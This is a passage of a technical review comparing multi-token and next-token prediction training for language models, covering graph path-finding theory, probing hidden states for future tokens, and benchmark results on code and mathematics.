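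Under next-token prediction (NTP), the gradient reaches layer 1 only through layer 2, and each layer can learn its part only after the other has. At the start of training, layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions, so the output is an average of whatever layer 1 has collected. The easiest way to make 6 more likely is for layer 1 to attend to positions where the middle node might be. Because the edges come in random order, the middle node could be in any of the first eight positions, but it is never in position 9. The gradient therefore pushes layer 1 away from copying the preceding number, even though the solution requires that step.

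In this graph, the token two places ahead is already in the question, so the extra head can predict it without looking ahead. Its loss trains layer 1 to copy that token.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on the extra head reading layer 1 directly. In the standard design of Gloeckle and colleagues, every head reads the trunk's final hidden state. Huang and colleagues had the extra head read layer 1 to match the weights they saw in trained two-layer networks.

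They also place the end node immediately before the start node, and assume that layer 1's attention depends only on how far back a position is. The second assumption matters because the extra head trains copying only at position 10, while the solution also needs it at position 4. Finally, they train layer 1 on the extra loss alone, then freeze it and train layer 2 on the middle node.

The result about NTP gives the direction of the gradient only at the start of training, so it doesn't prove that NTP never finds the solution. It also includes only the loss on the middle node, but NTP trains the model on the final node too. In this simplified setup, that target also sits one place back, so its loss would pull layer 1 towards copying.

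The solution is incomplete. After writing 6, the network would write 6 again instead of 0, because layer 1 still fetches the end node and layer 2 still looks up the node before it. Further training barely corrects this because the gradient from that error is close to zero.

When Huang and colleagues trained such two-layer networks, MTP succeeded and NTP failed. The copying pattern appeared only under MTP. The theory explains how MTP can make the hard step learnable, but it explains less convincingly why NTP fails.

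### A larger network

Huang and colleagues also examined attention in the ordinary eight-layer, 25-million-parameter transformers they had trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes. At the hard step, the NTP model, which had only learned to guess an arm, attended mainly to the start node, especially in layers 7 and 8. The successful three-token MTP model attended mainly to the end node, in layers 3 and 4.

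Several of the proof's assumptions don't hold in this check. The heads take the trunk's output as input, the start comes before the end in the question, and none of the three targets at the centre is the end node. The easiest target is one lookup back from the end, so copying alone isn't enough to predict it. A model that works backwards would be expected to attend to the end node, but the maps are averages over eight attention heads and 544 graphs, and they don't show the model following the arm node by node. Huang and colleagues didn't alter this attention to see whether the answer changed. The check therefore gives some evidence of reverse reasoning, but very little that gradient decoupling causes it.

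### Is tracing a path backwards planning?

The two-layer solution is a lookup that finds the end node in the list and names the node before it. It doesn't use the edge from 3 to 6 or check where the route starts, so it doesn't check whether any path leads from the start to the node it names.

On longer arms, the model has to repeat the lookup several times before it writes its first step. This counts as planning in the sense used here, but it doesn't involve comparing routes. Huang and colleagues' binary trees don't require a comparison either, because every node has only one parent and the path back from the end never branches.

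*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found the same backward order under a different objective. A discrete diffusion model learns to restore hidden tokens using the text on both sides. To answer a question, it starts with every answer token hidden and restores them in whatever order is easiest. On path-star graphs, it filled in the path from the end node back to the centre.

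The diffusion models needed far fewer training graphs than next-token models with nearly the same architecture, and the gap widened on larger graphs. The advantage disappeared when both had to predict only the first step after the centre, which prevented the diffusion model from writing the later nodes first. The advantage also disappeared when the next-token model wrote the route backwards. The benefit therefore came from the order in which the models wrote the nodes, which reduced a long search to a series of single lookups.

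Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models learned a shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. Their tests with faster decoding, where the model fills in several nodes at once, support this. On a 20-node route, a model that filled in one node at a time got almost every node right. With four nodes at a time, accuracy fell to 76%. With eight, it fell to 36% overall and about 4% in the middle of the route. The model depended on the nodes it had already written and couldn't reliably follow a long chain in a single pass.

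That criticism applies less to MTP. A model trained with MTP still writes from left to right, so it has to complete the whole backward search internally before it outputs the first node.

The diffusion models stopped working backwards when the setup no longer favoured it. When Trainin and colleagues made one fill in the first half of a ten-node route before the second, it worked forwards through the first half and mostly backwards through the second. When they built graphs with a junction near each end and named a node in the middle of the route, the model started from the middle and worked outwards in both directions. Working backwards therefore seems to be a response to graphs that branch in only one direction, and finding it in an MTP model is only weak evidence of how that model would handle a problem that branches both ways.

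Trainin and colleagues also show that next-token models can learn the original task. When trained on up to 50 million different graphs, the models passed 95% accuracy in most settings, but only if the loss also covered the description of the graph. Their accuracy jumped twice. The first jump came when the diffusion models reached their solution, which suggests that the next-token models had learned single lookups by then. The second came much later. The extra training targets came from the question and contained no part of the answer, so predicting the future isn't the only extra loss that can help a model learn this search.

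### Combining routes the model has never seen together

In the path-star task, every question includes its own map. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead studies models that must learn one fixed map from example routes. A next-token model has trouble combining those routes.

Suppose the training text contains two taxi rides. One goes from the gate past the mill and the bridge to the harbour, and the other goes from the ferry past the quay to the bridge. A passenger at the ferry asks to go to the harbour. The taxi should go to the quay first, but no ride to the harbour in the training text passes the quay.

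In a simplified one-layer model, the score of each possible next stop $k$, given the current stop $i$ and the destination $j$, is

$$W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{j,k}.$$

$W^M$ stores which stops are connected by a road, and $W^V$ stores which stops lie on the way to each destination. Under NTP, $W^V$ learns only what appears in the training rides, so it does not learn any link between the quay and the harbour.

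Two-token prediction adds a transfer matrix, $W^T$, which turns the scores for the next stop into scores for the stop $k'$ after it:

$$\sum_k \left(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{j,k}\right) W^T_{k,k'}.$$

$W^T$ learns from the ferry ride that the bridge follows the quay. When the model is at the gate on the way to the harbour, it has to predict the bridge two stops ahead. It can make the bridge more likely by raising the score of any stop that leads there, including the quay. Training therefore increases the entry in $W^V$ that links the quay to the harbour, which the passenger at the ferry needs.

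Zhong and colleagues checked this on a map of 100 nodes, with $W^T$ fixed to the true roads. In $W^V$, the average weight was 0.63 for links in the training routes, 0.34 for the new links that the theory predicts, and close to zero for the rest.

They then trained full one-layer transformers on many random maps and sorted the test routes by how far the start was from any node that the model had seen on a route to the same destination. The figures are percentages of correct routes:

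| Training | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two tokens, parallel heads | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Three tokens, parallel heads | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 |
| Two tokens, DeepSeek-style | 93.7 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 |
| Two tokens, next-token injection | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 |

Parallel two-token heads improved accuracy on routes that combine several training routes, as the theory predicts, but slightly reduced it on easier routes. Because most test routes were easy, overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.7%.

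Zhong and colleagues propose next-token injection, which adds the true next stop to the hidden state before the transfer matrix uses it. This gives the matrix a more reliable starting point while it learns the roads. On path-star graphs, supplying true tokens can let a module look up its answer in the question, but the question here contains no map to look it up in.

The parallel heads helped only in some settings. On 300-node maps, for routes in the two-step group, two-token prediction lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 50.1% with a 120-dimensional hidden state but raised it from 55.9% to 57.5% with a 320-dimensional one. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, parallel heads did worse than NTP at all five training sizes. With the most training data, parallel heads reached 76.3%, NTP reached 77.9%, and next-token injection with a six-layer transformer in place of the transfer matrix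 reached 85.7%.

### Roads that don't exist

The gradient that links the quay to the harbour has the side effect of giving some weight to roads that don't exist. At the gate, the model can also make the bridge more likely by raising the entry in $W^M$ for a road from the gate to the quay, even though there is no such road. In the 100-node test, these false roads had an average weight of 0.16, compared with 1.90 for real ones.

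In their 2026 paper on world models, Zhong and colleagues call such errors structural hallucinations. They reproduced the effect in a five-node linear model with the same layout as the two rides. NTP learned only the real roads, while two-token prediction also strengthened the forbidden crossings between the routes. They then measured it in six-layer transformers on a random map and on one that resembles city streets. For each test case, they chose a forbidden move towards a place that the correct route would soon reach:

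| Training | Forbidden move, random map | Forbidden move, street map | All legal moves, random map | All legal moves, street map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 0.003% | 0.002% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Four-token MTP | 0.010% | 0.013% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Four-token MTP with remedy | 0.006% | 0.008% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The combined probability of all forbidden moves matters more than the tiny probability of any one. If a model sampled its moves from these probabilities, a ten-step route on the random map would stay legal about 95% of the time after NTP training and 86% after four-token MTP training.

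The remedy, which Zhong and colleagues call latent semantic enhancement, adds two terms to the loss. If $\hat z_{t,k}$ is the vector from which the model predicts the token $k$ places ahead, and $E$ gives a token's embedding, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{MTP}} + \lambda_l\sum_{k=2}^{K}\lVert \hat z_{t,k} - z_{t+k-1}\rVert^2 + \lambda_s\sum_{k=2}^{K}\lVert \hat z_{t,k} - \mathrm{sg}[E(x_{t+k})]\rVert^2,$$

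with both weights normally set to 0.1. When the model at the gate predicts the bridge, the term with $\lambda_l$ pulls its forecast towards the hidden state it will have at the mill. A forecast that reaches the bridge by way of the quay should match that state less well.

The $\lambda_s$ term keeps the hidden states from becoming alike, which is a risk because the later hidden state has no stop-gradient. When Zhong and colleagues set $\lambda_l$ to 0.3 and removed the $\lambda_s$ term from two-token training, the average similarity between unrelated states on a random map rose from 0.07 to 0.44, and the share of successful routes fell from 91% to 85%.

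The remedy roughly halved the added probability of forbidden moves, leaving it above the NTP level. It also didn't solve the problem of long horizons. On a random map where the models had trained on only half of the possible trips, four-token MTP completed 87.7% of new trips without the remedy and 87.8% with it, while NTP completed 91.8% and two-token MTP with the remedy completed 92.7%. On the street map, however, the remedy raised four-token MTP from 95.7% to 97.2%, above NTP's 96.2%.

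Zhong and colleagues also trained larger models on shortest routes through Manhattan. Almost all of the models' routes were valid, whichever objective was used, so the researchers occasionally forced a legal but unexpected turn and counted how often the model still reached its destination. NTP succeeded 69.2% of the time, eight-token MTP 71.6%, and eight-token MTP with the remedy 73.3%. The 1.7-point gap between the last two is little more than the reported uncertainty of 1.4 points on each figure. MTP models were also worse than the NTP model at telling apart the legal continuations of two routes that differed in position or destination. Precision fell from 0.36 with NTP to 0.29 with eight-token MTP, and stayed at about 0.29 with the remedy.

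## Do the hidden states hold more about the future?

A model can get better at finding paths without storing more about later tokens in any one hidden state, so researchers have also measured the hidden states directly. The best evidence that training can make them hold information about tokens further ahead comes from next-latent prediction (NextLat), which trains a model to predict its own next hidden state. Ordinary multi-token prediction (MTP) seems to add information about only the next few tokens, and one study found no consistent difference between MTP and next-token prediction (NTP).

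### How a probe reads ahead

To probe for the token $k$ steps ahead, researchers freeze a trained model, run it over a body of text and record the hidden state $z_t$ at each position. For each offset they then train a matrix $A_k$ and a vector $b_k$ so that

$$P_k(x_{t+k}\mid z_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(A_k z_t + b_k)$$

gives the true token a high probability. In the taxi text, the probe for $k=3$ has to name the bridge from the hidden state at the gate. A linear probe like this one can only take weighted sums of the numbers in one hidden state. Unlike an MTP head with its own attention layer, it can't search the earlier text.

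A probe can still score well just because nearby text is often predictable from local statistics. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on 100,000 hidden states from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter NTP model. A baseline that used only counts of token pairs correctly predicted the token two places ahead 20.1% of the time. Pal and colleagues also kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

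Their best method was more than twice as accurate as that baseline. It inserts a hidden state into a separate run of the model, after a short prompt trained to bring out the state's contents. But the method also supplies any tokens between the hidden state's position and the token being predicted. For example, to predict "York" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", it receives "New" as well as the hidden state, so its score doesn't measure how well the hidden state alone predicts later tokens.

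The probe may also do the predicting itself. If a hidden state merely identifies the current token, a probe with enough training data can learn which tokens tend to come later. Even when the hidden state does contain information about later tokens, the model may not use it, as Ma and Rui found with rhymes. A causal intervention is needed to show that the model uses that information.

### Checking what the probe has learned

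Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

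| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost anything. Hidden states can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise. The same could happen when probing for future tokens if one training objective makes the current token easier to read than another does.

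Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve them, whereas a word's tag in real language depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the hidden states came from an untrained network, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

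Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort the probe needs. Suppose a sender knows all the tags and a receiver has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the tags in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. With $K$ possible tags, $B$ blocks and $n_1$ tags in the first block, the total length in bits is

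$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\ \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{b-1}(y_j \mid z_j)},$$

where $P_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$, $y_j$ is a tag and $z_j$ is its hidden state. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples gives a short code, while one that has to memorise gives a long code even if it ends up accurate. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the codes took 96,000 and 515,000 bits. Researchers could apply the same test to future tokens by checking whether a probe needs fewer bits with an MTP model's hidden states than with those of a matched NTP model.

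### Twenty tokens ahead in short stories

Teoh and colleagues did compare matched models, though only by the probes' final losses. They trained eight-layer models with a 1,000-token vocabulary on TinyStories, a collection of 2.7 million simple synthetic stories. They froze each model and trained a linear probe on it for each offset from 1 to 20. They then subtracted the loss of the NTP model's probe from the loss of each other model's probe at the same offset. Both probes predict the same text, so this removes much of the effect of local statistics.

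Probes predicted the next token clearly worse from the hidden states of MTP, joint multi-token prediction (JTP) and the Belief State Transformer than from those of NTP. Any advantage MTP and JTP had further ahead fell quickly with distance, even when Teoh and colleagues trained them to predict eight tokens beyond the next one. Probes on NextLat's hidden states matched those on NTP's at the next token and did best at long range, up to 20 tokens ahead, even when NextLat was trained with a horizon of one step.

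A one-step objective can reach that far through the chain of predictions that the belief-state theorem relies on. In another test with a one-step horizon, Teoh and colleagues removed the loss term that compares token probabilities and kept only the distance between hidden states. This version gave the best probe results 20 tokens ahead, so the information about distant tokens seems to come from predicting hidden states rather than from extra training on tokens.

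The comparison at the next token is unfair to MTP. An NTP model predicts the next token from its final hidden state with a single linear layer, so a linear probe only has to relearn that layer. For MTP, Teoh and colleagues probed the trunk's output, which still has to pass through a transformer layer in the next-token head. Part of MTP's apparent disadvantage may come from probing the network too early. But some of it is probably real, because when Teoh and colleagues trained larger models on web text and measured the models' own predictions, MTP and JTP predicted the next token less well than NTP. NextLat was also worse than NTP, by a smaller margin, so its match with NTP on short stories doesn't hold everywhere.

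Probing MTP's trunk may also have inflated its results at longer offsets, because the last layers of an NTP model concentrate on the next token and may discard information about later ones. Probing every layer of both models would show whether MTP adds information or only keeps it until a later layer than NTP does.

The NextLat probes may also be decoding a good summary of the past. If a story is about a girl called Lily and her dog, a hidden state that records both will help a probe predict words 20 tokens ahead, even if the model has no plan for the plot. An NTP model can store such details at earlier positions and retrieve them through attention, so a probe on its current hidden state may do worse even though the network as a whole has the same information.

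### Compact maps of Manhattan

Teoh and colleagues also trained models on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, with a horizon of eight for every method except NTP. They measured how compact the hidden states were by their effective rank. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of a table of hidden states show how much the states extend along each direction. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

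$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Hidden states spread evenly over three directions have an effective rank of 3. The models' hidden states had 384 dimensions, so their maximum effective rank was 384.

Teoh and colleagues tested the models' maps by giving each model pairs of routes that reached the same junction with the same destination, and counting how often it continued both the same way. They also replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one 75% of the time and checked whether the model still completed a valid trip.

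| Training | Effective rank | Same continuation | Valid trips | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 160.1 | 65% | 97.0% | 85% |
| MTP | 57.7 | 64% | 98.1% | 95% |
| JTP | 215.8 | 32% | 97.1% | 87% |
| NextLat | 52.7 | 71% | 98.7% | 95% |

MTP and NextLat had the most compact hidden states and handled detours best, but a hidden state can be compact without containing a planned route. One that stored only the taxi's position and destination could be very compact, and the model would still have to work out a route. One that stored only the next turn could be even more compact.

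Compactness also doesn't reliably correlate with the other results. JTP had the least compact hidden states but did slightly better than NTP on detours. MTP's effective rank was about a third of NTP's, but MTP was no more consistent when two routes reached the same place. MTP's rank may not describe its trunk, because Teoh and colleagues measured it after the next-token head. That head needs only enough information to choose the next turn and can discard what the other heads use.

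The detour scores are better evidence of planning because a model has to find a new way to the destination after each unexpected turn. However, they measure behaviour, not what the hidden states contain. How much MTP helps also depends on the setup. It helped much less in the similar test by Zhong and colleagues, where the models had learned shortest routes.

### Information shared with later choices

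Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a model's computation on the prompt and its later decisions. They avoided probes because a probe's loss depends on how predictable its target is. If the target token is always a comma, any probe can predict it, even from a hidden state that contains no information.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so they first compressed the hidden states into codes. A small network read the hidden states at every position of the prompt, from all layers but the last, and assigned them one of 256 codes. A second network had to reconstruct the hidden states from the code alone, which pushed similar states to share a code. Another pair of networks assigned one of 64 codes to the final hidden state at each later position, from which the model chooses its next token. Counting how often each prompt code $a$ occurred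 with each decision code $b$ gave

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If the prompt code says nothing about a later decision, this is zero.

They applied the method to NTP and MTP models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small (12 layers). On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, though slightly more slowly for the MTP models, which were trained with a horizon of four. On path-finding problems, it stayed high for later nodes. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prompt code in both kinds of model held more information about the second than the first, as one would expect if the models worked backwards from the goal.

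Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether the models represented a correct path that they didn't choose. Each graph had two correct paths to the goal and at least one decoy path that started in the same place but ended elsewhere. The paths shared no intermediate nodes. For problems the model solved, the researchers divided the prompt code's information about the unchosen correct path by its information about a decoy.

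| Intermediate nodes | Training | Accuracy | Unchosen path relative to decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NTP | 0.92 | 7.60 ± 0.78 |
| 2 | MTP | 0.88 | 6.29 ± 0.17 |
| 4 | NTP | 0.60 | 1.45 ± 0.01 |
| 4 | MTP | 0.85 | 1.82 ± 0.27 |

All the ratios are above 1, so both kinds of model represented the unchosen path more strongly than the decoy. MTP had higher accuracy and a higher ratio on the longer paths, but NTP scored higher on both measures on the shorter ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore found no consistent difference between the two objectives.

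The study gives only weak evidence that MTP has no effect on hidden states. On the path problems, MTP predicted just two tokens from each position, so when the model chose the first of four intermediate nodes, neither training target was near the goal. The compression also discards much of the information in the hidden states. With 256 codes, the summary of a whole prompt can hold at most 8 bits, but identifying two intermediate nodes out of 26 takes more than 9 bits and identifying four takes more than 18. The reconstruction error was 0.75 on the shorter paths and 0.59 on the longer ones, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a reconstruction of all zeros scores 1. The codes keep the information that most helps reconstruct the hidden states, so they could omit a plan that makes up only a small part of those states.

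Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked the method on artificial data whose true mutual information they knew, and it ranked the cases correctly. But in those tests each set of hidden states stood for one of only 1,024 labels, which is much simpler than a graph with several routes.

Their measurements also can't show whether MTP models hold more information overall. They divided the information at each later position by the highest value along the same sequence. A model with twice as much information about every later step would therefore produce the same curve. The ratio in the table has a similar problem, because it can rise either because the model represents the unchosen path more strongly or because it represents the decoy more weakly.

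The scoring also differed between path lengths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed each shorter path into a code, but for longer paths they averaged the information about each node separately. A high score on the longer paths could therefore mean that the model represented some of the right nodes without linking them. Including only solved problems adds another bias because the NTP model solved 60% of the longer problems and the MTP model 85%, so the two ratios come from different sets of graphs.

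A high ratio also doesn't show that a model compares paths, because a backward search from the goal reaches nodes on both correct paths and never reaches the decoy.

### Fitting new heads to a finished model

If an NTP model's hidden states already contained the token after next in a usable form, a new head should be able to predict it without any change to the trunk. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025) tested this in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, using Pythia models, which were trained only on next-token prediction. They froze all but the last layer and trained two copies of that layer as heads, one for the next token and one for the token after it. The task was German-to-English translation, where the source sentence makes the next tokens relatively predictable.

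For comparison, they computed the forecast implied by each model's next-token predictions, averaging over the plausible next tokens. The table shows how often the true token was among the five most likely.

| Method | 410 million parameters | 1 billion | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head on a frozen trunk | 50.0% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Heads and trunk trained together, best version | 59.0% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
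| Averaging over possible next tokens | 68.2% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 77.7% |

NTP models can therefore predict two tokens ahead quite well, but a single new layer can't recover most of that ability from the frozen trunk. Mehra and colleagues also applied the output layer to the trunk's intermediate layers. In larger models, the resulting predictions came close to the final next-token prediction early in the network, which suggests that the network had already specialised in predicting the next token and perhaps discarded information about later ones. In three of the four models, joint training worked best when the heads read a mixture of all layers instead of only the last one in the trunk.

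Training the trunk together with the heads closed between a quarter and a half of the gap, but made next-token predictions slightly worse in nearly every case. A trunk may still be able to learn to forecast, because Mehra and colleagues changed it only through small matrices added to its attention layers, during one pass over 200,000 sentence pairs. They also tested on only 50 sentences, or 1,000 tokens per model, so differences of a point or two mean little.

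The averaging method does well partly because it runs the whole network again for each candidate token. In the taxi text, it adds "mill" and uses every layer to predict what follows, then does the same with "church". The head has only one layer and no candidate token. An NTP model therefore seems to compute much of its forecast at the next position, once the token in between is available, and not in the hidden state that an MTP head would read.

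*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) gets later tokens from unmodified models in another way, by adding mask tokens that stand for the missing text. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, drafting tokens like this made generation up to 1.38 times as fast. The mask tokens give the network extra positions where all its layers can compute the forecast, using attention to the earlier text. An NTP model can thus produce some useful forecasts without new training, but this method can work even if the last ordinary hidden state doesn't contain them.

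Training with MTP from the start might move more of this work into that hidden state. Mehra and colleagues expect the strongest multi-token predictors to need such training, but they did not fit their heads to a trunk trained that way.

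## Do the gains carry over to text, code and mathematics?

Large models trained with multi-token prediction (MTP) often write better code than models trained with next-token prediction (NTP). Results in mathematics conflict, and average scores on multiple-choice tests hardly change. None of the large studies clearly measured how much two otherwise identical training runs differ by chance.

### Code, from small models to large

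Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code, giving the NTP and MTP models of each size the same number of parameters. They tested the models on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python exercises. The figures are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

| Parameters | MBPP, NTP | MBPP, four-token MTP | HumanEval, NTP | HumanEval, four-token MTP |
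|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

MTP made the smallest models worse and the largest ones better. This fits the idea that forecasting takes up capacity that small models need for other things. The MTP models also had three fewer trunk layers, to offset the extra heads, and those layers are probably a larger share of a small model's depth.

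In a separate comparison of 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens, four-token prediction raised MBPP from 30.0% to 33.8% and HumanEval from 22.8% to 24.0%. Eight-token prediction did worse than four-token prediction, scoring 30.7% on MBPP and 20.0% on HumanEval. After training on a trillion tokens, in four passes over the same data, the four-token model's lead on MBPP had shrunk to 2.4 points and its lead on HumanEval had disappeared.

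The biggest gain came from models that read and write single bytes, which are roughly characters, instead of tokens. Predicting eight bytes at once raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%, while predicting 32 raised it only to 23.0%. In this code, eight bytes amount to about three tokens and 32 bytes to about twelve. Much of next-byte prediction consists of finishing words. The eight-byte result shows that the extra loss can train a model to look beyond the current word, which is a much shorter range than planning a program requires.

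### After the extra heads are gone

All these models generated code using only the next-token head, so any gain had to come from that head and the trunk. Gloeckle and colleagues then tested whether the gain remained after further training. They took a 7-billion-parameter model pre-trained with four-token prediction, removed its three extra heads and fine-tuned it with next-token prediction on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. They fine-tuned the NTP model in the same way and generated 1,000 programs per problem at each of several settings.

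The model pre-trained with MTP solved more problems, with either one attempt or many. It also did better overall than a copy that kept its extra heads and the four-token loss during fine-tuning. The two models without extra heads had the same fine-tuning data and loss, so the difference between them must come from what pre-training left in the trunk and the next-token head. The MTP model was also three layers shallower, so greater depth can't explain its advantage. However, the experiment can't identify what the trunk had learned, because a tendency to plan would carry over to fine-tuning, but so would features that are better for some other reason.

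Results are less consistent with linear heads, which should leave more of the forecasting to the trunk. A four-token model with linear heads scored 33.6% on MBPP, almost the same as with transformer heads, but its 21.9% on HumanEval was below the NTP baseline.

Adding a multi-token prediction loss to a model already pre-trained with next-token prediction has worked less well. Gloeckle and colleagues trained Llama 2, one such model, on another 200 billion tokens of code. Four-token prediction lowered the HumanEval score from 31.4% to 27.9%. With three added layers, the HumanEval score was 28.7%, and the MBPP score rose from 39.6% to 42.5%. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the new loss disrupts the model too abruptly for it to recover fully. Cui and colleagues also found that standard multi-token fine-tuning scored below next-token fine-tuning on average in all three models they tested.

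### Conflicting results in mathematics

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that a model solves by writing out its steps. After training on 200 billion tokens of natural language, Gloeckle and colleagues' two-token model was clearly ahead of the NTP model, but after 500 billion, the NTP model was ahead. The four-token model was worse at both points.

Their explanation is that MTP helps a model learn the steps from limited data but hinders it once it knows them. They had seen something similar in small models trained on children's stories. They replaced the characters' names with random two-token names and measured how often a model could complete a name that had already appeared. Two-token prediction helped greatly in models of up to 30 million parameters, but not in those with 100 million or more. Adding books to the training text removed the advantage in all but the smallest models.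 In this case MTP helped small models learn a kind of copying that larger NTP models learn anyway.

Results from later studies conflict on GSM8K too. The table includes two ablations (comparisons that add or remove one component) from developers of deployed models. They appear in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains. Both ablations used mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each cell gives the percentage solved with NTP, then with MTP.

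| Study | Total parameters | Training tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* | 7 billion | 104 billion, then 4 billion of mathematics or 20 billion of code | 53.5 → 50.8 | 36.2 → 35.2 | 44.6 → 45.7 |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 71.6 → 67.8 | 47.8 → 54.1 | 65.7 → 67.2 |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, small | 15.7 billion | 1.33 trillion | 25.4 → 31.4 | 20.7 → 26.8 | 35.8 → 36.8 |
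| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, large | 228.7 billion | 540 billion | 72.3 → 74.0 | 44.5 → 53.7 | 61.6 → 62.2 |
| Kojic and colleagues | 14 billion | 105 billion | 30.6 → 33.6 | 20.7 → 31.1 | 36.8 → 36.8 |

In the first two rows, a model gets 16 attempts at each programming problem. Mahajan and colleagues also allow 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, and they use HumanEval+, which has stricter tests than HumanEval.

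The amount of training data doesn't explain the conflicting GSM8K results, because scores fell after a trillion tokens in one study and rose after 1.33 trillion in another. Model design may matter more. DeepSeek and JetBrains added one module to a full-sized trunk, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model in the first row had three trunk layers removed to make room for its heads. Mahajan and colleagues also tried a DeepSeek-style module, which scored 70.4% on GSM8K, much closer to NTP than parallel MTP was. But adding a module to a full-sized trunk takes extra compute. JetBrains put the increase in training time at 7%, while *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) criticises DeepSeek's ablation for ignoring the extra compute.

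### Do other targets work better?

Token order prediction (TOP), which ranks upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, did better than MTP on GSM8K. At 7 billion parameters it scored 55.6%, two points above NTP, but on the harder MATH benchmark it scored 20.4% against NTP's 21.7%. On code, the 1.8-billion-parameter TOP model beat NTP on HumanEval and trailed slightly on MBPP, while the 7-billion-parameter model trailed on HumanEval and led on MBPP. Both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, so this reversal looks more like chance than an effect of TOP on coding skill.

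Mahajan and colleagues trained models to predict a summary of the later text, a method they call future summary prediction (FSP). They compared it with NTP, parallel MTP and a DeepSeek-style module in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and report gains of up to 5% on mathematics and code. The gains depend heavily on the baseline. With summaries learned by a second language model, the 8-billion-parameter FSP model scored 35.1% on MATH, 4.2 points above MTP but only 0.9 above NTP. On GSM8K it scored 70.5%, above MTP but below NTP. On HumanEval+ it scored 6.3 points above NTP but no higher than MTP, even though training took twice the compute. At 3 billion parameters, the DeepSeek-style module was better than FSP at code.

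The same study shows that predicting further ahead can hurt performance. When the extra head was trained to predict a single token drawn at random from the next 32, the model scored below NTP on all six benchmarks, with GSM8K down to 59.8%. Training the head to predict which tokens would appear in the next 100, regardless of order, brought GSM8K back up to 71.4%. Exact distant tokens are mostly unpredictable, so they make a poor training target even if some information about later text would be useful.

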